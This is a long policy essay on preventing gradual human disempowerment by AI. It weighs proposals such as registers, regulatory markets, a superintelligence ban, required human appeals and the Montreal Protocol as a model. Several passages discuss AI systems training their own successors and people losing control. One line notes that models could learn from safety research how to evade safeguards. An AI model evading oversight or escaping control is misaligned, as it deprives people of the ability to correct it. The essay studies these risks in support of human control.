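Governments have begun using AI to write laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about stolen water meters that Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe as the first law written entirely by AI. The councillor who proposed it revealed ChatGPT's role only after the vote. Schneier and Sanders also report that about 20% of state legislative staff in the US were using AI by the end of 2024, and another 40% were considering it. Judges have consulted AI on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes, and may have no duty to disclose it.

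The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, when its cabinet approved a system that would use AI to draft laws and track their effects. Officials expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations. The department's general counsel reportedly told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect, only good enough.

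None of this proves that people have lost control of lawmaking. Officials have always signed texts that others drafted, and an expert who reads an AI draft closely may control it better than a busy minister controls a civil servant's. Speed is more worrying, because if drafts arrive in minutes and reviewers have no more time than before, people will approve a growing share of the text without really judging it. We can also learn little about democracies from the Emirates, which are among the few states where oil most plausibly helped keep rulers in power.

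AI companies and their investors have become large political donors. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Voters benefit when wealthy donors disagree, but a campaign for regulation that depends on an AI company's money may be slow to propose rules that would hurt that company.

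Public opinion leans against the larger fund's position. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only one in ten were more excited than concerned. But people who worry about an issue don't necessarily vote or organise around it. Leicht observes in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that most people have not cared much about AI policy, leaving small interest groups to fight over it. By late 2026, the federal bills suggested that politicians had begun to expect voters to care more.

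### Jedlička's case that people will resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, count only feedback that worsens disempowerment and omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, strikes and refusal.

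Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. People also tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

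Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Other countries could compare themselves with one that kept people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind economically, and that the most powerful economies would then be those where people had the least say.

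Jedlička's most useful point is that people respond to what they believe is coming. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to AI might organise early enough to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when such anticipation becomes strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly long before the technology reaches the feared threshold. This would partly escape the Collingridge dilemma, because the public would act while it still had leverage, before the harm was apparent.

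Acting on beliefs is risky because they may be wrong. Jedlička notes that whether AI caused a layoff matters less politically than whether the public blames it. A campaign could therefore win protection for jobs that AI never threatened and overlook a benefits office where staff kept their jobs but no longer decide claims.

The charge against Kulveit and colleagues is somewhat overstated. They discuss protest, regulation and checks between institutions, but expect these to weaken. Jedlička's examples don't settle whether that would happen. The Hollywood writers could bargain because the studios still needed scripts from them. The Luddites had less success because the British government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Past resistance makes it very likely that people will object to losing control, but it is much weaker evidence that objecting will work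 once employers and governments no longer need them.

People may also object to disempowerment less than Jedlička expects. Leicht suggests that it could at times "feel soothing" if it came with generous payments. Jedlička similarly allows that people who depend on AI for income or companionship could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. He also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that the record of past societies correcting themselves partly reflects survivorship bias. Disempowerment might even proceed gradually, as forecast, for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

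Jedlička gives good reasons not to forecast by default that human power will decline smoothly and unopposed. Those reasons don't refute the argument that correction gets harder as people become less necessary, and that difficulty would make early resistance more valuable.

### AI that strengthens legislators and citizens

Schneier and Sanders think AI can either concentrate power or spread it, depending on who controls it and for what. A legislator with few staff often relies on lobbyists to turn a principle into a workable bill. A trustworthy AI system under the legislator's control could let the office draft the bill itself. But if party leaders or interest groups choose what the system writes, using it gives them more power.

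AI could also help representatives listen to the public. The Scottish Parliament is funding open tools for large public consultations, and in Japan the legislator Takahiro Anno and his party, Team Mirai, build AI applications to engage with voters. At the benefits office, similar tools could sort 10,000 complaints and show a committee that 600 of them concerned the same badly drafted rule. Someone on the committee's staff should still read a random sample of the originals, because otherwise the committee will learn only what the software selected.

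Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with faster opponents. A claimant's delegate could read the file, find the error and lodge an appeal within minutes. This would greatly help people who can't afford a lawyer, but it would give them more leverage only if the law obliged the office to respond. If the office's own AI could dismiss the appeals just as quickly, claimants would gain very little.

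Legislatures also need advice that doesn't come from the companies they regulate. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it withdrew the office's funding in 1995. Asterisk's essay recommends reviving it or creating a modern equivalent, so that members could check claims about AI without relying on lobbyists or the executive. The essay also supports a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Under the bill, whistleblowers could go to federal court if the Department of Labor had not decided their case within 180 days, so an unfriendly administration could delay a case but not stop it. Both measures would cost little compared with the sums now going into AI politics, and both would be useful even if the forecast of disempowerment were wrong.

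### Evidence that would favour each side

The dispute is partly about the future, but several things that researchers can already observe would count for one side or the other.

| What to watch | Would favour Kulveit and colleagues | Would favour Jedlička |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes over automation | They fail more often where AI already does most of the work | Workers in heavily automated offices still win concessions |
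| Elections | Parties that promise limits on AI win, but governments don't enforce the limits | Governments enforce the limits and keep them under business pressure |
| Public revenue | Schools and political rights suffer as taxes on work shrink | Both hold up |
| AI-drafted laws | Legislators pass texts that neither they nor their staff can explain | Staff catch deliberate errors in test drafts, and citizens' objections change bills |
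| Public concern | It fades as people get used to AI, even where they have lost influence | It produces lasting organisations before the harm is severe |

Strikes may provide the earliest evidence, because unions already bargain over AI and employers differ widely in how far they have automated. A fair comparison would have to allow for other reasons strikes fail, such as high unemployment or weak labour law. It should also include disputes in which workers never went on strike because they could see that their employer could operate without them.

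## Deciding which choices cannot be taken in small steps

If people lose leverage as AI replaces them, a legislature may have to make some decisions while it can still enforce them. A decision point is a choice that officials cannot split into small trials, because making it removes later options or changes who decides. Abolishing every claimant's right to have a person reconsider a refusal might be a decision point, but buying the advice system was not one for the benefits office, because the manager could switch it off.

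Schulman and Lustick gave general reasons why small steps do not work well for some problems. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether AI presents any choices that cannot be taken in small steps, and whether anyone could recognise them in time.

### Limits that mainly buy time

Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing gradual disempowerment will take comprehensive regulation, international coordination and major changes to society. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to help pay for human work in important sectors.

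Kulveit and colleagues call limits on AI influence mostly stopgaps, because they don't expect them to hold for long. If AI does the work better, people gain by getting round the limits, and the greater its advantage, the more they gain. Suppose the law requires a caseworker to decide every claim, and leaving the decision to software would save the office $30 a claim. With 100,000 claims a year, the manager can save $3 million a year by letting caseworkers sign the system's proposals unread. Kulveit and colleagues say limits may still be useful while researchers look for something more robust, but they admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of how institutions could use highly capable AI and still leave people with meaningful influence.

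This weakens the case for a single comprehensive law, because nobody has yet written a plan for a legislature to adopt. The legislature can keep a few limits in place while people work on the plan, and it should prefer limits that are easy to maintain and hard to fake compliance with.

### Hadfield's registers and regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wants lawmakers to change how governments make and enforce rules before deciding what the rules should be. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that "normal legal methods" will not be enough if AI develops as its builders expect, because AI will disrupt the legal system that is supposed to regulate it.

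One proposal is a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. A model would not have to pass any test to be registered, but businesses that bought an unregistered one would face penalties, much as employers do if they hire someone without checking their right to work. The government could then halt a model's use quickly by suspending its registration.

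Hadfield also proposes a register of AI agents, systems that can plan and act on a general instruction. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might sign supply contracts, set prices and hire people, and a supplier it cheated would need to know who to sue. Courts could use the register to identify who is legally answerable for the agent, and officials could revoke its registration if it broke the law.

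The most unusual proposal is a "regulatory market", which Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to devise the tests. Every AI company would have to sign up with one of them, and a regulator whose methods failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence. Hadfield reasons that officials can judge results even when they don't know how best to achieve them.

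That works best for results that people can count, such as accidents involving driverless cars. Human control has no comparable measure yet. A private regulator competing for the business of the benefits system's supplier might count every claim as under human control if a caseworker had clicked "approve".

All three proposals combine a large decision with small ones. A statute creates the register or the market, and officials then adjust thresholds and licences as they learn. The off-switch is the most useful part against the drift. Like an expiry date on the permission to automate, though, it works only while the benefits office can still run without the system.

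### From transparency to blocked releases

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has moved from supporting small policy steps toward supporting larger ones. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might become dangerous but could not tell what the danger would be or how to test for it. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws such as SB 53, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures, partly to give lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

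Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that the risks have now arrived, citing mainly the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He wants governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and audits and the power to block or reverse a release. Lindblom would have had little reason to object to the sequence, in which a modest rule comes first and a stronger one follows once there is evidence for it. Its weakness is that it takes time, and Amodei himself thinks recent policy is at least a year behind the technology.

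Aircraft regulation also divides into small steps. Requiring every airliner to have a certificate was a large decision, but regulators now certify one design at a time and can ground it after an accident. Blocking an AI model would similarly delay one release. Reversing a release is harder, and it is practically impossible once a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone may have kept a copy.

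Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using safety to seek regulations that would slow its rivals, and that the company denies this. A larger limitation here is that Amodei's tests concern what a model might do to the public, so a model could pass all of them and still end up deciding every benefit claim in the country.

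### Letting AI train its successors

The clearest candidate for a decision point is whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian in December 2025 that people would have to decide this by 2030 (*ULTIMATE RISK AI PIONEER WARNS OF DANGER OF HUMANS LOSING CONTROL*). Landymore reports in *Risky Business* that Kaplan thought the choice might come as early as 2027. Kaplan believed it could start a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment when people lose control. By June 2026, Clark was writing that each version of Claude might soon build the next one without human involvement (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

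Kaplan urged governments and society to take part in "the biggest decision", but they have no procedure for doing so. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's research agenda includes working out how to run a "fire drill" that would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions during an intelligence explosion. For now, the companies decide. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge, which was not to train any model until it could promise that its safeguards were good enough. Fortune noted that a few months later the company was advocating a pause in AI development. Both positions may be sincere, since a company might want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone. But a pledge that a company can withdraw when competition gets harder is a poor way to keep a decision point in place.

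There may also be no single day when anyone makes this decision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that AI would take over large fractions of the leading companies' research and engineering during 2026. Within a year or two, their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. A company on this path hands a little more work to AI each month, as the benefits office did, and may never hold a meeting about whether people should still direct the research.

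The phrase "recursive self-improvement" makes the point harder to find because it covers such different things. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the range. At one end, a model suggests many small changes to its own design and software tests them and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have done in some form for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the world's entire research community. A law against "self-improving AI" could ban routine tools or have almost no effect, depending on which meaning a court applied.

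### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to the institute's announcement, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

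This is a clear example of a large decision. Its two conditions have merit because they put the burden of proof on developers and give the public a say, which it currently lacks in Kaplan's decision. But the one-sentence statement leaves open who would enforce the ban, who would judge whether scientists agreed, and how to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. That last question is hard because developers often can't predict what a larger model will be able to do.

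The ban would also do little about the slower forms of the drift, because software can decide benefit claims, tax matters and court cases without outperforming people at essentially everything.

International rivalry is another obstacle. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). A government that believes this will think a ban means losing, unless it trusts its rivals to obey the ban too.

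### Von Neumann's small, correct decisions

People have looked for a master plan for dangerous technology before. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann published an essay on whether humanity could survive nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate. He thought bans would fail because the useful and harmful sides of these technologies were too closely entangled. He also doubted that people would abolish war, since their resolve to do so after 1918 had lasted only about twenty years. He instead endorsed "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" as a safeguard.

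Caleb Watney, who leads public policy work at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies this to AI in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He points out that von Neumann also expected new political forms to be necessary and most first guesses about them to be wrong. Over the following decades, governments set up an international nuclear inspectorate, treaties on testing and proliferation, and a hotline between Moscow and Washington. Some measures went too far and, in Watney's view, made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation. Others came late, including the ban on atmospheric tests, which governments agreed to 18 years after Hiroshima. At least twice, avoiding a nuclear war depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer.

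I don't read this history as a clear success for small steps. Luck played a part, and some of the decisions were large, including the treaty in which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. But nobody in 1955 could have written down the whole system in advance, which is von Neumann's main point.

Watney gives a recent example of how a firm rule about AI could have been wrong. Two or three years ago, safety researchers generally favoured including their own research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted. Many now favour leaving it out, because models can learn from that research how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law based on the earlier view would have required developers to do something that now looks dangerous.

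Watney still rejects ordinary incrementalism. He thinks governments may not have a decade for trial and error and should be ready to support measures that would seem radical today. He wants governments to build the capacity to make important decisions well before they know what those decisions will be, as *Radical Optionality* also recommends. He therefore accepts that decision points may exist, but doubts that anyone can draw up a reliable list of technical ones now.

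### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor go further in opposing drastic measures. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity, which transformed the economy slowly. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories, jobs and training around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic intervention.

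In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that the activity does harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Controls on nuclear weapons have lasted better, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no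 such bottleneck, they argue, and other developers can match the best models within months. A government that tried to contain dangerous abilities would therefore have to keep extending its controls, perhaps to published models and the movements of researchers.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and firms that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. They admit that governments have neglected this work. It requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas restricting a company may take only an order from the executive branch.

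Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the slower pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. The forecast of slow effects has rested on this from the start, so rapid AI progress in 2026 does not by itself refute it. They want serious reform of institutions. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers AI agents had written on open-ended research problems. Those results appeared in July, and if METR's trend has continued, time horizons have more than doubled since.

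Narayanan also argued in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human scientific insight. AI systems have since settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so that claim now looks weak. In the same talk, he made a distinction that may hold up better, which is that a computer can check a proof but nobody can so easily check whether a research programme or a welfare policy is good.

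*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can arrive slowly and still differ in kind from earlier ones, and better benchmarks would not answer that objection. AI can decide people's benefit claims, for example, which electricity could not do. Resilience, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe it, is also mainly preparation for shocks such as cyberattacks, and the drift may not produce a shock. Some of their thinking still applies, since spare caseworkers and a second supplier would make the benefits office more resilient in their sense.

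Narayanan is a leading opponent of drastic intervention, but he rejects one outcome as firmly as anyone who fears disempowerment. He calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, "already dystopian", even if the AI does exactly what its designers intended. He also says that his framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

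### Four criteria

Four questions can help a legislator tell a decision point from an ordinary choice:

- Would it be impossible, or ruinously expensive, to undo?
- Would a small trial fail to show what full adoption would do?
- Would it remove options that people may want later?
- Would it change who decides, so that those who come to regret it may lack the power to reverse it?

These criteria don't deserve equal weight. A town that demolishes its old market hall can't undo the demolition, but the council keeps all its powers and can treat the next building better. Almost any purchase removes some option. A change in who decides is more serious, because it can make every later mistake harder to correct. A reasonable rule would treat a choice as a decision point if it changes who decides and meets at least one other criterion.

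The rule identifies choices that deserve a deliberate vote, but it doesn't determine how that vote should go. Giving women the vote, for example, changed who decided and was very hard to undo, and it was right. The rule excludes letting such a change happen as a by-product of a software contract.

| Choice | Can people undo it? | Would a small trial show the harm? | Does it remove later options? | Does it change who decides? | Verdict |
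|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself without human direction | Perhaps not, if copies spread or rivals follow | Partly; a few generations may not show what many would do | Probably, if researchers stop understanding the models | Yes, it removes people from the design of later models | Decision point once nobody has to approve each successor |
| Legal personhood or property for AI | On paper, but less easily once AI holds large assets | Partly, with a cap on assets | Possibly, if wealth buys resistance to repeal | Only if no person controls the assets | Decision point for property that no person controls |
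| Lethal force without human approval | Never for the dead; the policy is reversible until rivals copy it | For accuracy, yes; for its effect on political power, no | Possibly, through an arms race | Yes | Decision point, above all for force against a country's own people |
| Binding government decisions without appeal to a person | At first; later the experienced staff are gone | Yes in one office, less so across a state | Slowly | Yes | Decision point when the law removes the last human appeal |

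None of the four is a decision point in every form, so a legislature has to find the part that is.

For self-improvement, that part is the approval of each successor. A law could require people to test each AI-trained model, and a named person to approve it, before developers let it train another. Developers could still automate much of the research, and Kaplan's one enormous choice would become a series of smaller ones. But the approver might come to rely on AI to interpret the tests, and could then approve models without checking them, like a caseworker who signs without reading.

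The proposals on legal personhood conflict. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will need AI agents that can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in their own names. Roman law gave similar powers to towns and associations, and later law gave them to companies, because tracing every deal back to individual members was too expensive. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest restricting what AI can own. A legislature could address much of both concerns by requiring each agent to carry insurance or a deposit for claims against it, while a person or an ordinary company owned everything else. It should also keep property rights separate from political rights, because American companies began as ways to trade and can now spend money on political campaigns.

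A ban on automated lethal force can be too broad. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person may react too slowly. A ban on all automatic fire would leave crews exposed, and navies would probably ignore it. The greater danger to human control is a government that no longer needs soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Clark discussed Anthropic's "red lines" on automated weapons with Gillespie (2026) in *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?* The Defense Department's retaliation over them showed that they are no substitute for a law.

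Keeping the right to appeal to a human is cheap and probably the easiest of the four to put into law. If the benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, refuses a fifth of them, and a tenth of the refused claimants appeal, it will receive 2,000 appeals a year. If each officer handles 200 of them, the office needs ten officers, compared with the 400 people it would need to run without software. Those ten would need regular practice at deciding claims and the authority to overrule the system.

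### When the large decision is the mistake

Rules usually outlast the evidence for them, and a ban also has the support of companies that have paid to comply and don't want newcomers exempted.

How sure a legislature should be before it acts depends heavily on how long a mistake would last. Suppose a ban on one use of AI forgoes benefits worth 10 a year if that use would have been harmless, and prevents a loss of 1,000 if it would have been disastrous. If a mistaken ban lasts 30 years, the lost benefits total 300, and the ban is worth having only if the chance of disaster is above about 23%. If the legislature can correct the mistake after three years, the loss is 30 and the chance need only be above about 3%.

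These numbers are invented, and they apply only if everyone obeys the ban and three years is enough to learn whether the danger was real. If three years is too short, the legislature will have to renew the ban on the same weak evidence, and the low threshold no longer applies. Even so, a ban that is easy to revisit needs a much weaker case than one that isn't. This favours the narrow limits in the table over a general prohibition, because a narrow limit gives up fewer benefits while it lasts.

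A large decision can also stop other governments from running the trials that would expose its faults. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the dangers of AI very seriously, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he did not think Anthropic's draft federal bill was clearly better than no bill at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. If Congress sets a national minimum and lets states go further, it can settle the main question without ending the states' experiments.

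### When small steps go past the point

Von Neumann asked for small decisions that were also correct. If a hundred decisions each have a 99% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. This hardly matters for most policies, because officials fix the one or two mistakes and continue, but it does matter if one of the hundred was a decision point and nobody recognized it as one.

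A mistaken ban is easier to notice than a mistaken series of small steps past a decision point. Everyone knows the ban exists, and the companies it hurts will complain every year, whereas the small steps may leave no law to repeal and no clear date when the decision was made. But a ban also has hidden victims, such as patients who would have benefited from a treatment that nobody developed, so public complaints don't reveal all the harm it does.

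The benefits office could pass the point through changes that looked routine. One year, software screens appeals and sends the difficult ones to a person. The next year, claimants must ask for a person, and later they must explain why they need one. Then the office sets a target for how few requests it accepts. A legislature could prevent this with one sentence saying that no refusal is final until a person with the power to overturn it has considered the claimant's objection. The office could still make each of those changes unless it left a claimant with no such person, in which case any claimant could take the office to court.

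## Preparing a large decision before it is needed

A law that requires a person to make the final ruling on every appeal is one large decision, and it leaves the benefits office free to make hundreds of small ones. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed this combination as a general method in 1967 and called it mixed scanning. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines the method as a hierarchy, with fundamental decisions at the top and incremental decisions that either prepare for them or work out their details.

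The 1967 article compares the method to watching the weather with two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other zooms in on areas where the first image shows something worth a closer look. Lindblom's root method would examine the whole sky in full detail, and the branch method would look mainly where storms had formed before.

Etzioni thought that students of incrementalism often overlooked the large decision behind the small ones. US defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output within a year of the start of the Korean War, then stayed near the new level for the rest of the decade. Someone who studied only the later budgets would find small adjustments and miss the earlier decision to spend far more.

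Two of Etzioni's rules suit the drift particularly well. Officials should hold a full review at set intervals even if everything seems to be going well, because they may now be able to see a danger that they couldn't see earlier. They should also put the costly, hard-to-reverse steps late in the sequence. Under the second rule, the benefits office would test its manual fallback before it let software decide any claims.

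Mixed scanning depends on someone recognising which decisions are fundamental, and the criteria for decision points only partly solve that problem. Mixed scanning also doesn't ensure that anyone will change direction when a review produces unwelcome findings.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is probably the best example of a large decision that governments improved in small steps. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments agreed to little more than cooperation on research. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen steeply since their records began in the 1950s.

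The protocol governments signed in Montreal in September 1987 was modest. It froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. If governments had stopped there, chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising.

But the negotiators had also agreed on how to change the cuts. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can then "adjust" the timetable for any chemical already on the list. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. An adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without each parliament having to ratify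 it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The parties used this power quickly. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries got about ten more years, and the London meeting created a fund to help them pay for the phase-out. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a government gained little by refusing to join.

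Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. In 2022 the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising even though governments reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

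### What may not transfer

CFCs came from a small number of companies, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Frontier AI models also come from a few companies, so a treaty on the models could likewise focus on a few producers. But the drift happens in the offices and firms that use AI, and governments can't negotiate with all of them.

The owner of a refrigerator doesn't care which gas cools it. Chemical companies could therefore sell substitutes for CFCs, and once they had them, they had a commercial reason to accept a ban. The substitute for software that decides claims is usually a caseworker, whose employment earns the software supplier nothing. But many CFC substitutes appeared only after companies knew that a ban was coming, and some electronics makers even found cheaper ways to clean circuit boards. A firm date might similarly encourage software suppliers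 to design systems that keep people involved.

Measurement is the hardest part to copy. Ozone has a unit of measurement, decades of records and instruments that don't depend on what governments report. An indicator such as the share of claims decided by people depends on records kept by the office that wants to automate, and its meaning is open to argument.

The treaty's adjustment power applies better to AI. A legislature could require that people decide a minimum share of benefit claims, start with a low minimum, and let a regulator raise it after each expert review. The regulator could tighten the rule for the kinds of decisions the law already lists but would need a new law to add others. The legislature could also copy the treaty's exemptions for essential uses, which let manufacturers keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after 1996.

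### Radical Optionality

The Montreal negotiators knew which chemicals to restrict. With AI, governments may have to prepare for a decision before they know what it will be about. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that they avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the capacity to regulate well later. Both generally expect new technologies to benefit society, but they cite the Montreal Protocol as a case where governments had to step in. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

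1. Within ten years, AI may bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

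Most of the measures give governments information. Developers would publish some of it and send the more sensitive parts to a federal agency. An abandoned federal rule would have required only an email every few months from each of about five companies. Audits and protection for whistleblowers would follow. Governments would also test models themselves, help companies guard them against theft, and hire far more experts, possibly including a "reserve corps" from the private sector that they could call on in an emergency.

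Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost under $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another law to change the $100 million threshold, whereas a regulator could have updated it much sooner.

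The plan is "radical" because of how much money and political capital it would use. Its rationale is that the stakes justify a measure many times over if it has even a 5% chance of improving the outcome. This is a decent argument for spending money, since testing models is cheap compared with most of what governments do. It is weaker for political capital, because a legislature that devotes a session to hiring rules has less time for everything else.

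A government following the plan would mostly look for the drift in the wrong place. It would learn from developers' reports what a model can do, but not what thousands of offices have handed over to it. The general approach would still work if governments applied it to those offices. Retired caseworkers, for example, could form a reserve corps of their own.

To reduce the risk that a government with more power will misuse it, Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers and suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They say less about the risk that a government will have the power to act and not use it. One reader of Bullock's (2026) shorter version of the essay replied that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem. Another pointed to a Supreme Court ruling a week earlier that allowed the president to fire members of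 the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build up an expert staff there.

Even the capacity may not appear by itself. Watney estimates that the federal testing centre, CAISI, would need about $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan. He sees essentially no downside to this, and says it hasn't happened because of inertia, other priorities and a lack of political interest. In Australia, officials had good legal advice against Robodebt years before the government acted on any such advice.

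### Waiting for a shock

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones theorize that government policy goes through long periods of stability broken by bursts of large change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), they and their colleagues trace the pattern to limited attention. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to a small group of specialists, who mostly make small adjustments. Congress and the president can deal with just a few issues at a time, and large changes tend to happen when an issue reaches them.

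Federal budgets fit this description. Yearly changes in 60 categories of US spending from 1947 to 2003 included more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would have. Lindblom's account therefore holds for most programmes in most years, but not for the occasional very large change.

Crime policy made such a leap in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all increased at the same time, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After that, these three measures of attention no longer rose and fell together, and specialists took over crime policy again.

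According to Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, specialists can keep an issue to themselves by presenting it as dull, technical or largely solved, so that outsiders stay away. The software that drafts benefit letters already seems dull, so the office, its supplier and a few finance officials could decide its future for years without anyone hiding anything.

A shock can break up such an arrangement. Watney notes that within a year of Sputnik, the first satellite, the United States had created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a large education programme. Most American biosecurity policy dates from the short period after the anthrax attacks of 2001. He expects at least one similar period for AI policy and wants well-tested proposals ready for it, because legislators in a hurry will otherwise use whatever proposals are at hand.

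The drift may never produce a day like that. If AI does cause a shock, it may well be a cyberattack, and legislators would probably use the window to pass laws on cyberattacks.

The theory allows for bursts without a dramatic event. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand, where grains falling one at a time can eventually set off a landslide. Slow automation might build pressure in the same way, especially if many people who expected office careers can't start them. But the pressure has to come from growing dissatisfaction, and in the benefits office people are becoming more satisfied. People would also have less leverage in a late burst than in an early one.

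### Triggers at AI companies

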